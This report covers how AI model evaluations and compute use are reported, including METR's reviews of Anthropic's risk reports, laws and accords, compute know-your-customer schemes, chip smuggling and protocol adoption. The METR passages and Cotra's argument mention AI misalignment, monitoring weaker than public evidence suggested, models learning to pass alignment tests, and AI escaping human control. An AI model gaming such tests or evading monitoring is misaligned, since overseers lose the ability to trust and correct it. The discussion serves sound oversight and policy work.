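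Third parties do much of the testing after a model's release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources of post-release results on topics such as bias and privacy. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from the models' developers. The other 20 came from developers that tested their own models alongside those of others. The study found that third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers did.

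Third parties can't replace developers, though, because an outside researcher can ask a public model thousands of questions but usually can't find out what data the developer trained it on or switch off its filters. The study's interviews suggest that developers give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators want them. A host or regulator may therefore need both kinds of report, and would then have to work out whether they describe the same version under the same conditions.

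*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. A reviewer checks a model report against a list of criteria and gives one point for each criterion the report meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and none for the rest. The standard's designers tried it on existing reports to check that the wording was clear.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the others left out. All three were relatively weak at providing example test questions and a detailed list of elicitation conditions. The second weakness is more serious for anyone who uses or builds on the models, because without a detailed list, a company that adds a search tool can't tell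 whether the developer already tested the model with one.

The developers wrote those reports before STREAM existed, so they weren't ignoring it. A total score under such a standard can also mislead. A report that met nine of ten criteria but omitted the model version would score 90%, yet readers couldn't tell which model its results describe.

### What changes when a reviewer sees more

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a nonprofit, show what gets lost between a company's internal report and the public one.

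In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning goals or habits their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

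Examples that appeared only in the internal report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report could have reached the same verdict of low risk while trusting the monitoring too much. The difference in trust will matter when more capable models arrive, because good monitoring could still protect people after a verdict based on an earlier model's limited abilities no longer applies.

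METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The reviewers also doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had more access this time and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic withheld more of the evidence from the public, redacting most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

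Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A regulator who reads the table at least knows what to ask for, whereas someone viewing a stripped image can't tell that anything is missing.

Small differences in wording can also matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote about its research speed in the public and private versions of the August report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public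 statement was consistent with this, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure well below two.

In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Reviewers who look closely also find ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic from the report alone. But by the time of the review, METR's own tests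 and the absence of public reports of such automation had convinced it that the conclusion was right.

All of these examples come from one company, Anthropic, which let an outsider compare the internal and public versions of its reports. They don't show that its public reports are worse than its competitors', because outsiders can't find such differences at a company that lets nobody make the comparison.

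### Who has agreed to report

Several laws and agreements now ask developers to report on their models, but they ask different companies for different things.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on marking AI content, sets out how to comply. Its safety chapter asks signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of the most capable models before it is released.

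Meta declined to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers reporting to the regulator, and not the transparency chapter, which covers what downstream companies receive. Both companies still have to obey the AI Act. For the parts they did not sign, they can't use the code as a convenient way to show that they comply, so the AI Office has to examine whatever they offer instead.

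California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with computing power above a set threshold. All of them must publish some basic information when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims and gives large developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents.

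On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an outside auditor assess them and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

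The accord gave no dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place and aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord's reporting chain leads to the company's own board, so a customer who fine-tunes a model, or a host that runs it, may learn nothing from the audit unless the company shares the results.

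Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. Both run cloud services that offer other companies' models, so two of the largest model hosts are outside it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

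| Company | EU code for general-purpose models | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Meta | Declined | Signed | Did not sign |

Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House accord, and Meta took part in METR's pilot assessment, even though the company looks like a consistent holdout in Europe. A missing signature therefore shows little about how much a company reports elsewhere. Even when companies do sign, their signatures show little until someone compares what they promised with what they publish.

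These gaps are all voluntary. Meta could sign the EU code at any time, and customers, investors or governments could press it to. SB 53, however, deliberately exempts small developers below its thresholds. Public pressure might persuade such a developer to publish a report, but only legislators can require it to.

Lawmakers have a good reason for such thresholds. A detailed risk assessment can cost a start-up a large part of its budget, and the most capable models generally come from companies that can afford one. But a small company can start from a large company's open weights. It may inherit most of the abilities described in the original report, remove the safeguards and still fall below every threshold. A narrower rule could apply to the change itself, for example by requiring any commercial host that removes a model's safeguards to tell its customers and the original developer. This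 would cost much less than a full evaluation, though it would not cover people who run altered models at home.

### Confidential and public reports

Companies have good reasons to keep some results private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems.

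Confidentiality mainly helps developers share information with reviewers. If every document a reviewer saw became public, a developer would have a reason to show reviewers less and write less down. The October review depended on examples that Anthropic hadn't published. Without private access, METR might have been as confident in the company's monitoring as other readers.

Everyone who relies on the review then has to take the reviewer's word. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this is good enough yet. Financial auditors can apply settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether a model has simply learned to do well on alignment tests. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, more of them need to see it, and standards are hard to develop from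 private judgements.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, and argues that this alone can't create public trust. Publication also helps evaluation results reach customers, hosts and users. A host is often the only party that knows it has altered a model, but if the evaluation report is confidential, the host can't know that the alteration has invalidated the report.

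The two sides disagree most about the evidence behind a verdict. Publishing exact test questions, or the methods that got past a safeguard, could help an attacker. A company usually takes much less risk by publishing the model version, whether the safeguards were on, the kinds of tools used, and roughly how much effort went into testing. A customer or host needs these details to notice that a result no longer applies.

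Publishing the conditions wouldn't have settled the dispute over Anthropic's research speed, because the evidence itself was sensitive. Using more than one independent reviewer could help there, much as Chrome requires timestamps from more than one log operator. If METR and a second team read the same private report and reached different conclusions, the public would learn how much the verdict depended on the reviewer. But the developer still decides which reviewers get access, and under a voluntary accord it can stop granting access altogether.

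## Reporting the use of computing power

A regulator can ask for an evaluation report only if it knows that a model exists. Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a town. This is hard to do without several other companies noticing, so governments have looked to computing power, or *compute*, to find out who is building such models.

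The usual measure of computing power is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argue that more operations typically produce a more capable model, so a government can use a threshold to focus on the few developers at the frontier. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. A threshold set at GPT-4's level would exempt nearly everyone except those few developers.

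### What each company can see

A chip may pass through several companies before a developer uses it. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, might sell to a server manufacturer, which sells to a data centre owner, which leases machines to a cloud provider, which rents them out by the hour.

| Party | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its direct buyers and how many chips each bought | Later owners and users |
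| Reseller or server maker | The next buyer | Who uses the chips in the end |
| Data centre owner | The site's power use and who rents the space | What the tenants compute |
| Cloud provider | The customer's name, the hours on each chip and how the chips are connected | The customer's code and data, and what the customer rents elsewhere |
| Developer | The total operations, the model and its purpose | Where its provider got the chips |

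Only the developer knows how much computing power it used in total, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to understate the amount. A cloud provider is a more independent source but sees only the computing power it supplied.

A few cloud companies could report on the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, without the developers' help. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity the two use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Google, by contrast, trains models in its own data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the rules should cover such in-house use too, so that a company can't escape them by supplying its own computing power.

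### Customer checks by cloud providers

Banks have to verify who their customers are, a duty known as *know your customer*. Egan and Heim propose something similar for cloud providers:

1. The provider converts a customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, into a number of operations.
2. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider verifies the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, and asks what the computing is for.
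3. The provider keeps watching for changes, such as a customer who said it was running a finished model but whose usage looks like training.
4. The provider reports customers who match a government description of high risk. Warning signs could include unclear funding, or an order much larger than today's leading models need.

Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can probably distinguish training from other work and count the operations without reading a customer's code. The provider can't tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

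From 1972 to 1985, US regulators didn't enforce the rules requiring banks to report transactions above $10,000, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but also to more evasion. Some customers broke larger sums into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, a practice called *structuring*.

### A training run split over four providers

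Developers could avoid having a training run reported by splitting it among cloud providers. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26. If it rents from four providers and splits the run equally, each handles only 3 × 10^25 operations. None of them would report the run, even if all four followed the rules.

Splitting a run this way isn't technically difficult if the developer trains the quarters one after another. It starts at the first provider, then copies the unfinished model to the second and continues there. Training at several sites at once is harder because the sites have to keep exchanging updates, but Google has said it trained Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model, across several data centres.

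A government office could detect the split if all the providers reported their customers' totals to it, including those below the threshold, and if it could tell that the four customers were the same developer. The developer could hide this by renting through four companies with different names, which is why Egan and Heim want providers to identify the ultimate owners. They also suggest that providers share information with one another, though US competition law may restrict this.

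The scheme can still fail if one provider doesn't report. With reports from only three of the four, the office sees 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

Setting a lower threshold for providers than for developers would help. If providers had to report any customer above 10^25 operations, all four would report this developer, and three reports would be enough to justify an inquiry. The developer would need at least twelve providers to stay unnoticed. But a lower threshold would also cover many more customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the most capable models.

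### Reporting rules in the United States and Europe

The United States had a reporting duty for a little over a year. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, through Executive Order 14110, to collect reports from AI developers and from owners of large computing clusters. The department then proposed two rules, one for cloud providers and one for developers.

| Measure | Who reports | When | Status |
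|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers and owners of large clusters | Training above 10^26 operations, or a cluster that can do 10^20 a second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed US cloud rule (January 2024) | Cloud providers, about foreign customers | A foreign customer trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks | Apparently never final |
| Proposed US developer rule (September 2024) | Developers and owners of large clusters | Quarterly, above thresholds like those in the order | Apparently never final |
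| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Training above 10^25 operations | In effect since August 2025 |

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before either rule was final. The cloud rule also relied on a 2021 order, so the revocation removed only part of its legal basis. The cloud rule would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but not American ones. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this requirement to domestic customers who use enough computing power to train a leading model.

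The order's two thresholds also left a gap. The cluster threshold applied to machines in a single data centre and corresponds to about 100,000 chips that each do 10^15 operations a second. About a third as many chips can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months, as the next calculation shows. The owner of such a cluster would not have had to report it, even if the developer renting it had to report the training run.

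In the EU, developers have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. The Act counts all operations, wherever they took place, so splitting a run doesn't remove the duty. But cloud providers have no such duty, so the Commission has no second set of routine reports to compare with the developers' reports.

### How many chips a hidden run needs

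A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second rarely works at full speed, because it spends time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, it does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days.

If the world had ten million such chips, accounting for 99% of them would leave 100,000 unaccounted for, enough for three of these runs at once.

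The real stock is larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all AI chips sold had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that estimate to 8 January 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth in total capacity at 2.6 times a year, which would bring the stock to the equivalent of about 36 million H100s by December 2026.

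| Stock of chips | 1% of the stock | Simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100,000 | 3 |
| 15 million (January 2026) | 150,000 | 4 |
| 36 million (extrapolated to December 2026) | 360,000 | 11 |

The calculation uses an H100's approximate speed with 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who can train with those would need about half as many chips.

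The world's AI computing power is easier to account for because a few companies own most of it. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of it at the end of 2025, so reports from these five companies would cover most of the stock. The other 29% of the 15 million H100-equivalents would still be enough for about 135 runs, although most of those chips belong to companies with no interest in hiding anything.

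### Smuggled chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the controls. Whoever ends up with the smuggled chips is unlikely to report them to the US government. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The routes involve purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a company that imported $4.6 billion of equipment.

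Estimates of the total differ, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?* | Over 450,000 chips | Advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 |
| Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags* | Over 1.5 gigawatts | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China |
| Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* | About $3 billion | One possible route, in 2024 and 2025 |
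| Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* | Almost half of China's AI computing power | Smuggled chips plus chips that Chinese companies use remotely |

The first two estimates are hard to reconcile. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips. The 1.5 gigawatts therefore corresponds to about 1.1 million H100s if it covers whole data centres, or about 2.1 million if it covers only the chips. Newer chips use more power each, which would reduce both figures, and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate may cover a longer period than Tavenner's. Even so, the true number could easily be twice or half of any one estimate.

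At H100 speeds, 450,000 chips could complete 14 runs of 10^26 operations each in 90 days. Probably no one could use them that way, because smuggled chips go to many buyers, who also need them for other work.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how little a chip maker may know, or choose to find out, about where its products go. Drawing on reporting by The New York Times, McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore company became its owner. The ownership changed three weeks after the United States banned chip sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience of running data centres. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and bought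 billions of dollars' worth of chips, which suppliers could send without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One company's refusal did little while others were willing to sell the same chips. Investigators haven't established how many chips Megaspeed received, whether it sent any to China, or what Nvidia knew.

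Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Hendrix (2026) reproduces the hearing in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

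Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he hadn't believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling." He didn't say how many chips had been diverted, which McGuire considers the most important question at the hearing. Huang also told senators that he couldn't be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. That is reasonable if Nvidia has only its own sales records to go on, but Nvidia is better placed than most companies to act as a gatekeeper, and it could require customers to report resales as a condition of supply.

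### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that US law prohibited from buying certain chips could use them without smuggling, by renting access over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia. Egan and Heim described this gap in 2023. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals because a provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip.

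The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, began to address remote use in 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain chip exports to China. A broader rule followed on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule treats foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies as Chinese.

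The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the rule applies above about 760 H100s. That many chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so the rule covers far smaller customers than the 2023 reporting duty did.

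The rule also covers computing power split across sites, by adding up the total across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. A customer that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies might still escape the rule, especially if it trains at one site after another. Each exporter's duty also depends on what it knows about how the buyer will use the chips, and Megaspeed's suppliers could say they knew only that they were supplying a Singaporean cloud company.

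Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Licence applications should give BIS a better record of where chips go, but a licence is not a report on what anyone trained.

Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly instead of through chip exports. Nanos and colleagues expect the bill to advance. McGuire expects Congress to pass three export control measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

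### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers may include in the annual defence bill, would require a way to verify that exported chips haven't gone to prohibited countries. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips.

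In the last of these, a trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs the reply with a key that others can't copy. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

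An owner can also disconnect the chip. A chip that stops reporting is only weak evidence of wrongdoing, because some honest owners keep their machines offline for security. Regulators could require chips to stop working after a period without checks. That would deter smugglers, but an outage in the checking service could then shut down legitimate data centres.

Companies disagree in public about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Nvidia already has a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate helps detect smuggling.

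*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and could choose a method other than inspections. Any inspections would be "periodic". Rehman objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice.

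A location check also can't detect rental. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia to train a model, every chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia.

### Estimates that don't need anyone's cooperation

A government can also compare what companies report with evidence from other sources. If chip makers sold 15 million chips and owners reported 12 million, the government would know that three million were unreported, even if the owners who didn't report them never responded to its inquiries.

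The error in estimates of the chip stock is much larger than the number of chips a hidden run would use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from financial reports, company statements and media coverage. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction. Errors for different chips may partly cancel out in the total. But even if the figure of 15 million were accurate to within 10%, the error could be as large as 1.5 million chips, enough for 46 hidden runs that each use about 0.2% of the stock.

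A government could get more accurate sales figures than Epoch AI by requiring chip makers to report their exact sales, but it would still have to allow for chips that have broken or have not yet been installed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If two weeks' worth were still in boxes at the end of the quarter, they would amount to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than nine hidden runs would use. When an auditor found a gap of that size, the usual explanation would be chips in storage.

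Estimates for individual companies are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had the computing power of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google has but not how it divides them among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

Power use is more helpful at a particular site. The 32,000 chips for one run draw about 22 megawatts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much in total, so a hidden run would add about 45 megawatts to an electricity company's records. If a site draws that much and its owner reports 5,000 chips, an inspector has a good reason to visit. Doubling is approximate, and if a site needs 2.2 times its chips' power, the estimated number of chips will be 10% too high. Power use also doesn't show whether the chips are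 training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Trade records provide another check. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Comparing the records can reveal smuggling because the smuggler has to deceive only the Malaysian government. Importing the servers doesn't break Chinese law, so the buyer has little reason to hide them in China. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 80,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each, including the server. If Tavenner's figure of 450,000 smuggled chips is right, most of them came by other routes or don't appear in these records.

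A model sometimes contains evidence of the chips its developer used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of these restricted chips in models from China. Such traces could show the kind of chip, but not whether the developer smuggled it or rented it in another country.

All these methods are better at revealing large omissions than at finding one hidden run. They could show that half of a country's chips are unaccounted for, or that an owner's report is badly wrong, which would help inspectors decide where to look.

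### Privacy, cost and the value of the threshold

Cloud customers worry about confidentiality. Some providers offer services that make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data, and Egan and Heim expect a strong backlash against any rule that weakened this. They reply that a provider can calculate the number of operations from billing records. That protects the customer's code, but a rival would still be very interested in how much computing power OpenAI was using for its next model. A government office that combined every provider's records would hold this information for the whole industry, so it would be an attractive target for spies.

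Banks' experience suggests that customer checks could also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They expect a much lower cost for cloud providers because only a handful of customers would cross the threshold. This argument is weaker if regulators lower the threshold to catch split runs, or extend the duty to small providers so that developers can't use them to avoid the checks. A large cloud company can add a few checks to its existing ones, while a small one may have to hire its first compliance staff.

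A more basic objection is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the number needed halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and about 8,000 chips could train it in 90 days. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. Some specialised models that could help with biological or chemical weapons already need relatively little computing power, as Egan and Heim acknowledge.

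They recommend reviewing the threshold regularly and using other safeguards for small, specialised models. The threshold can still identify the leading developers because they keep using more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more of the leading companies' models but misses smaller ones that are as capable as last year's leading models. If regulators lower the threshold to cover these smaller models, they will have to collect reports on many more customers, and objections about privacy and cost will become harder to answer.

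## Designs that work when some participants stay out

Every system described so far has holdouts, and many of them will stay out for years. How much this matters depends on the design. If one of five cloud providers doesn't report its largest customers, a government still learns about those of the other four. But an image's manifest reaches the viewer only if every company that handles the image preserves it, so one holdout can leave the viewer with no information. Engineers who develop internet standards know the problem of partial adoption well, because nobody can make the whole internet change at once.

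### What the first participant gains

A design can tolerate holdouts if the first party to adopt it benefits even alone and each later adopter adds to the benefit. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) calls a protocol *incrementally deployable* if early adopters benefit even when the rest of the internet doesn't support it.

One example is network address translation, which lets several devices in a home share one internet address. A household that installs it benefits at once and needs nobody else's agreement. Inter-domain multicast had much less success. It would have let a broadcaster send one copy of a live stream for routers to duplicate on the way to viewers. But every router between the broadcaster and a viewer had to support it, and the benefit went mainly to the makers of applications, not to the routers' owners. Most companies sent a separate copy to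 each viewer instead.

*Path Aware Networking* (Dawkins, 2021) reviews a group of networking techniques, most of which failed to spread, and finds that their technical quality had little to do with the failures. According to the review, a technique that helps nobody until everyone adopts it is unlikely to spread widely or quickly, and this probably applies to any future proposal too.

These lessons come from cases that engineers chose, not from a random sample of protocols. Oversight also differs from most of these cases because an AI company may not want outsiders to know what its agent did, whereas a household wants its devices online. The first adopter of an oversight system therefore often has to gain from a side benefit.

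Secure Shell (SSH) is a tool for controlling distant computers over an encrypted connection. Rosasco and Larochelle argue in *Lessons from the Success of SSH* that it largely replaced an insecure older tool because it did the same job and was easier to use. People also used it mostly within their own organisations, so each organisation could switch without waiting for others.

Some of the AI mechanisms pass this test better than others:

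| Design | What the first adopter gains alone | What each further adopter adds |
|---|---|---|
| A company logs everything its own agents do | It can find and fix its own mistakes | More of each task that crosses several companies |
| A platform labels content from its own AI tools | It can tell its users where that content came from | Labels for one more company's content |
| A developer publishes the conditions of its tests | Business customers can judge whether the results apply to them | A comparison with one more model |
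| A cloud provider reports its largest customers | Nothing, and it may lose customers who value secrecy | A more complete total for each developer |
| Every company in a chain preserves a manifest | Almost nothing | Almost nothing until the last one joins |

Reporting by cloud providers passes only the second half of the test. Providers have little reason to start reporting voluntarily, but if a law required it, the reports would be useful even before every provider complied.

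### How many have to join before joining pays

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model how parties decide whether to adopt a protocol. Each party has a fixed cost and a benefit that grows as others adopt, and it waits until the benefit exceeds the cost. If the first few adopters would lose money, nobody starts, even when everyone would gain if they all adopted at once.

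Suppose joining costs each party 1 and brings a benefit of 3 once everyone has joined. The share x that must join before it pays depends on how the benefit grows on the way:

| How the benefit grows | Benefit at share x | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly at first, then more slowly | ln(1 + 19.1x) | 9% |
| In proportion to the share | 3x | 33% |
| Only if four other links in a chain also take part | 3x⁴ | 76% |

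Ozment and Schechter use a formula like the one in the top row, assuming that a network's most valuable connections come first. The bottom row applies their reasoning to a five-link chain in which each of the other links takes part independently with probability x. A design that doesn't need the whole chain can therefore start to spread much sooner.

Ozment and Schechter list several ways to reach the point where others adopt a technology without further pressure. A government can require everyone to adopt it, or only enough parties that the rest follow. Someone can subsidise the cost or bundle the technology with something useful. Some organisations are large enough to benefit from using it internally, as companies did when they bought fax machines to connect their own offices.

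Parties can also agree to adopt a measure at the same time. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) gives the example of World IPv6 Launch, which promoted a new system of internet addresses. Companies feared that if the change caused faults, their customers would move to competitors that hadn't switched. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, got competitors to switch at about the same time. AI platforms could likewise agree to introduce labels together if they fear losing engagement to a platform that shows none.

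Other designs bypass participants that stay out. Out-of-band signatures do this for phone calls, and manifest stores do it for images. Estimates based on chip sales don't require the chips' owners to participate.

### When a gatekeeper insists

A company that gains nothing from a scheme may still join if the firms it depends on insist. Let L be the yearly profit it would lose if all of them refused to deal with it, s the share of that profit that depends on gatekeepers demanding participation, and C the yearly cost of taking part. Joining pays when

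s × L > C

Suppose a company makes a profit of €400,000 a year from resizing images, and signing its changes would cost €60,000. It will sign only if the platforms that demand signatures account for more than 15% of its profit. If one platform that accounts for 10% demands them, the company would rather lose that €40,000 than sign. If a second platform that accounts for 8% makes the same demand, the company would lose €72,000 by refusing, so it signs.

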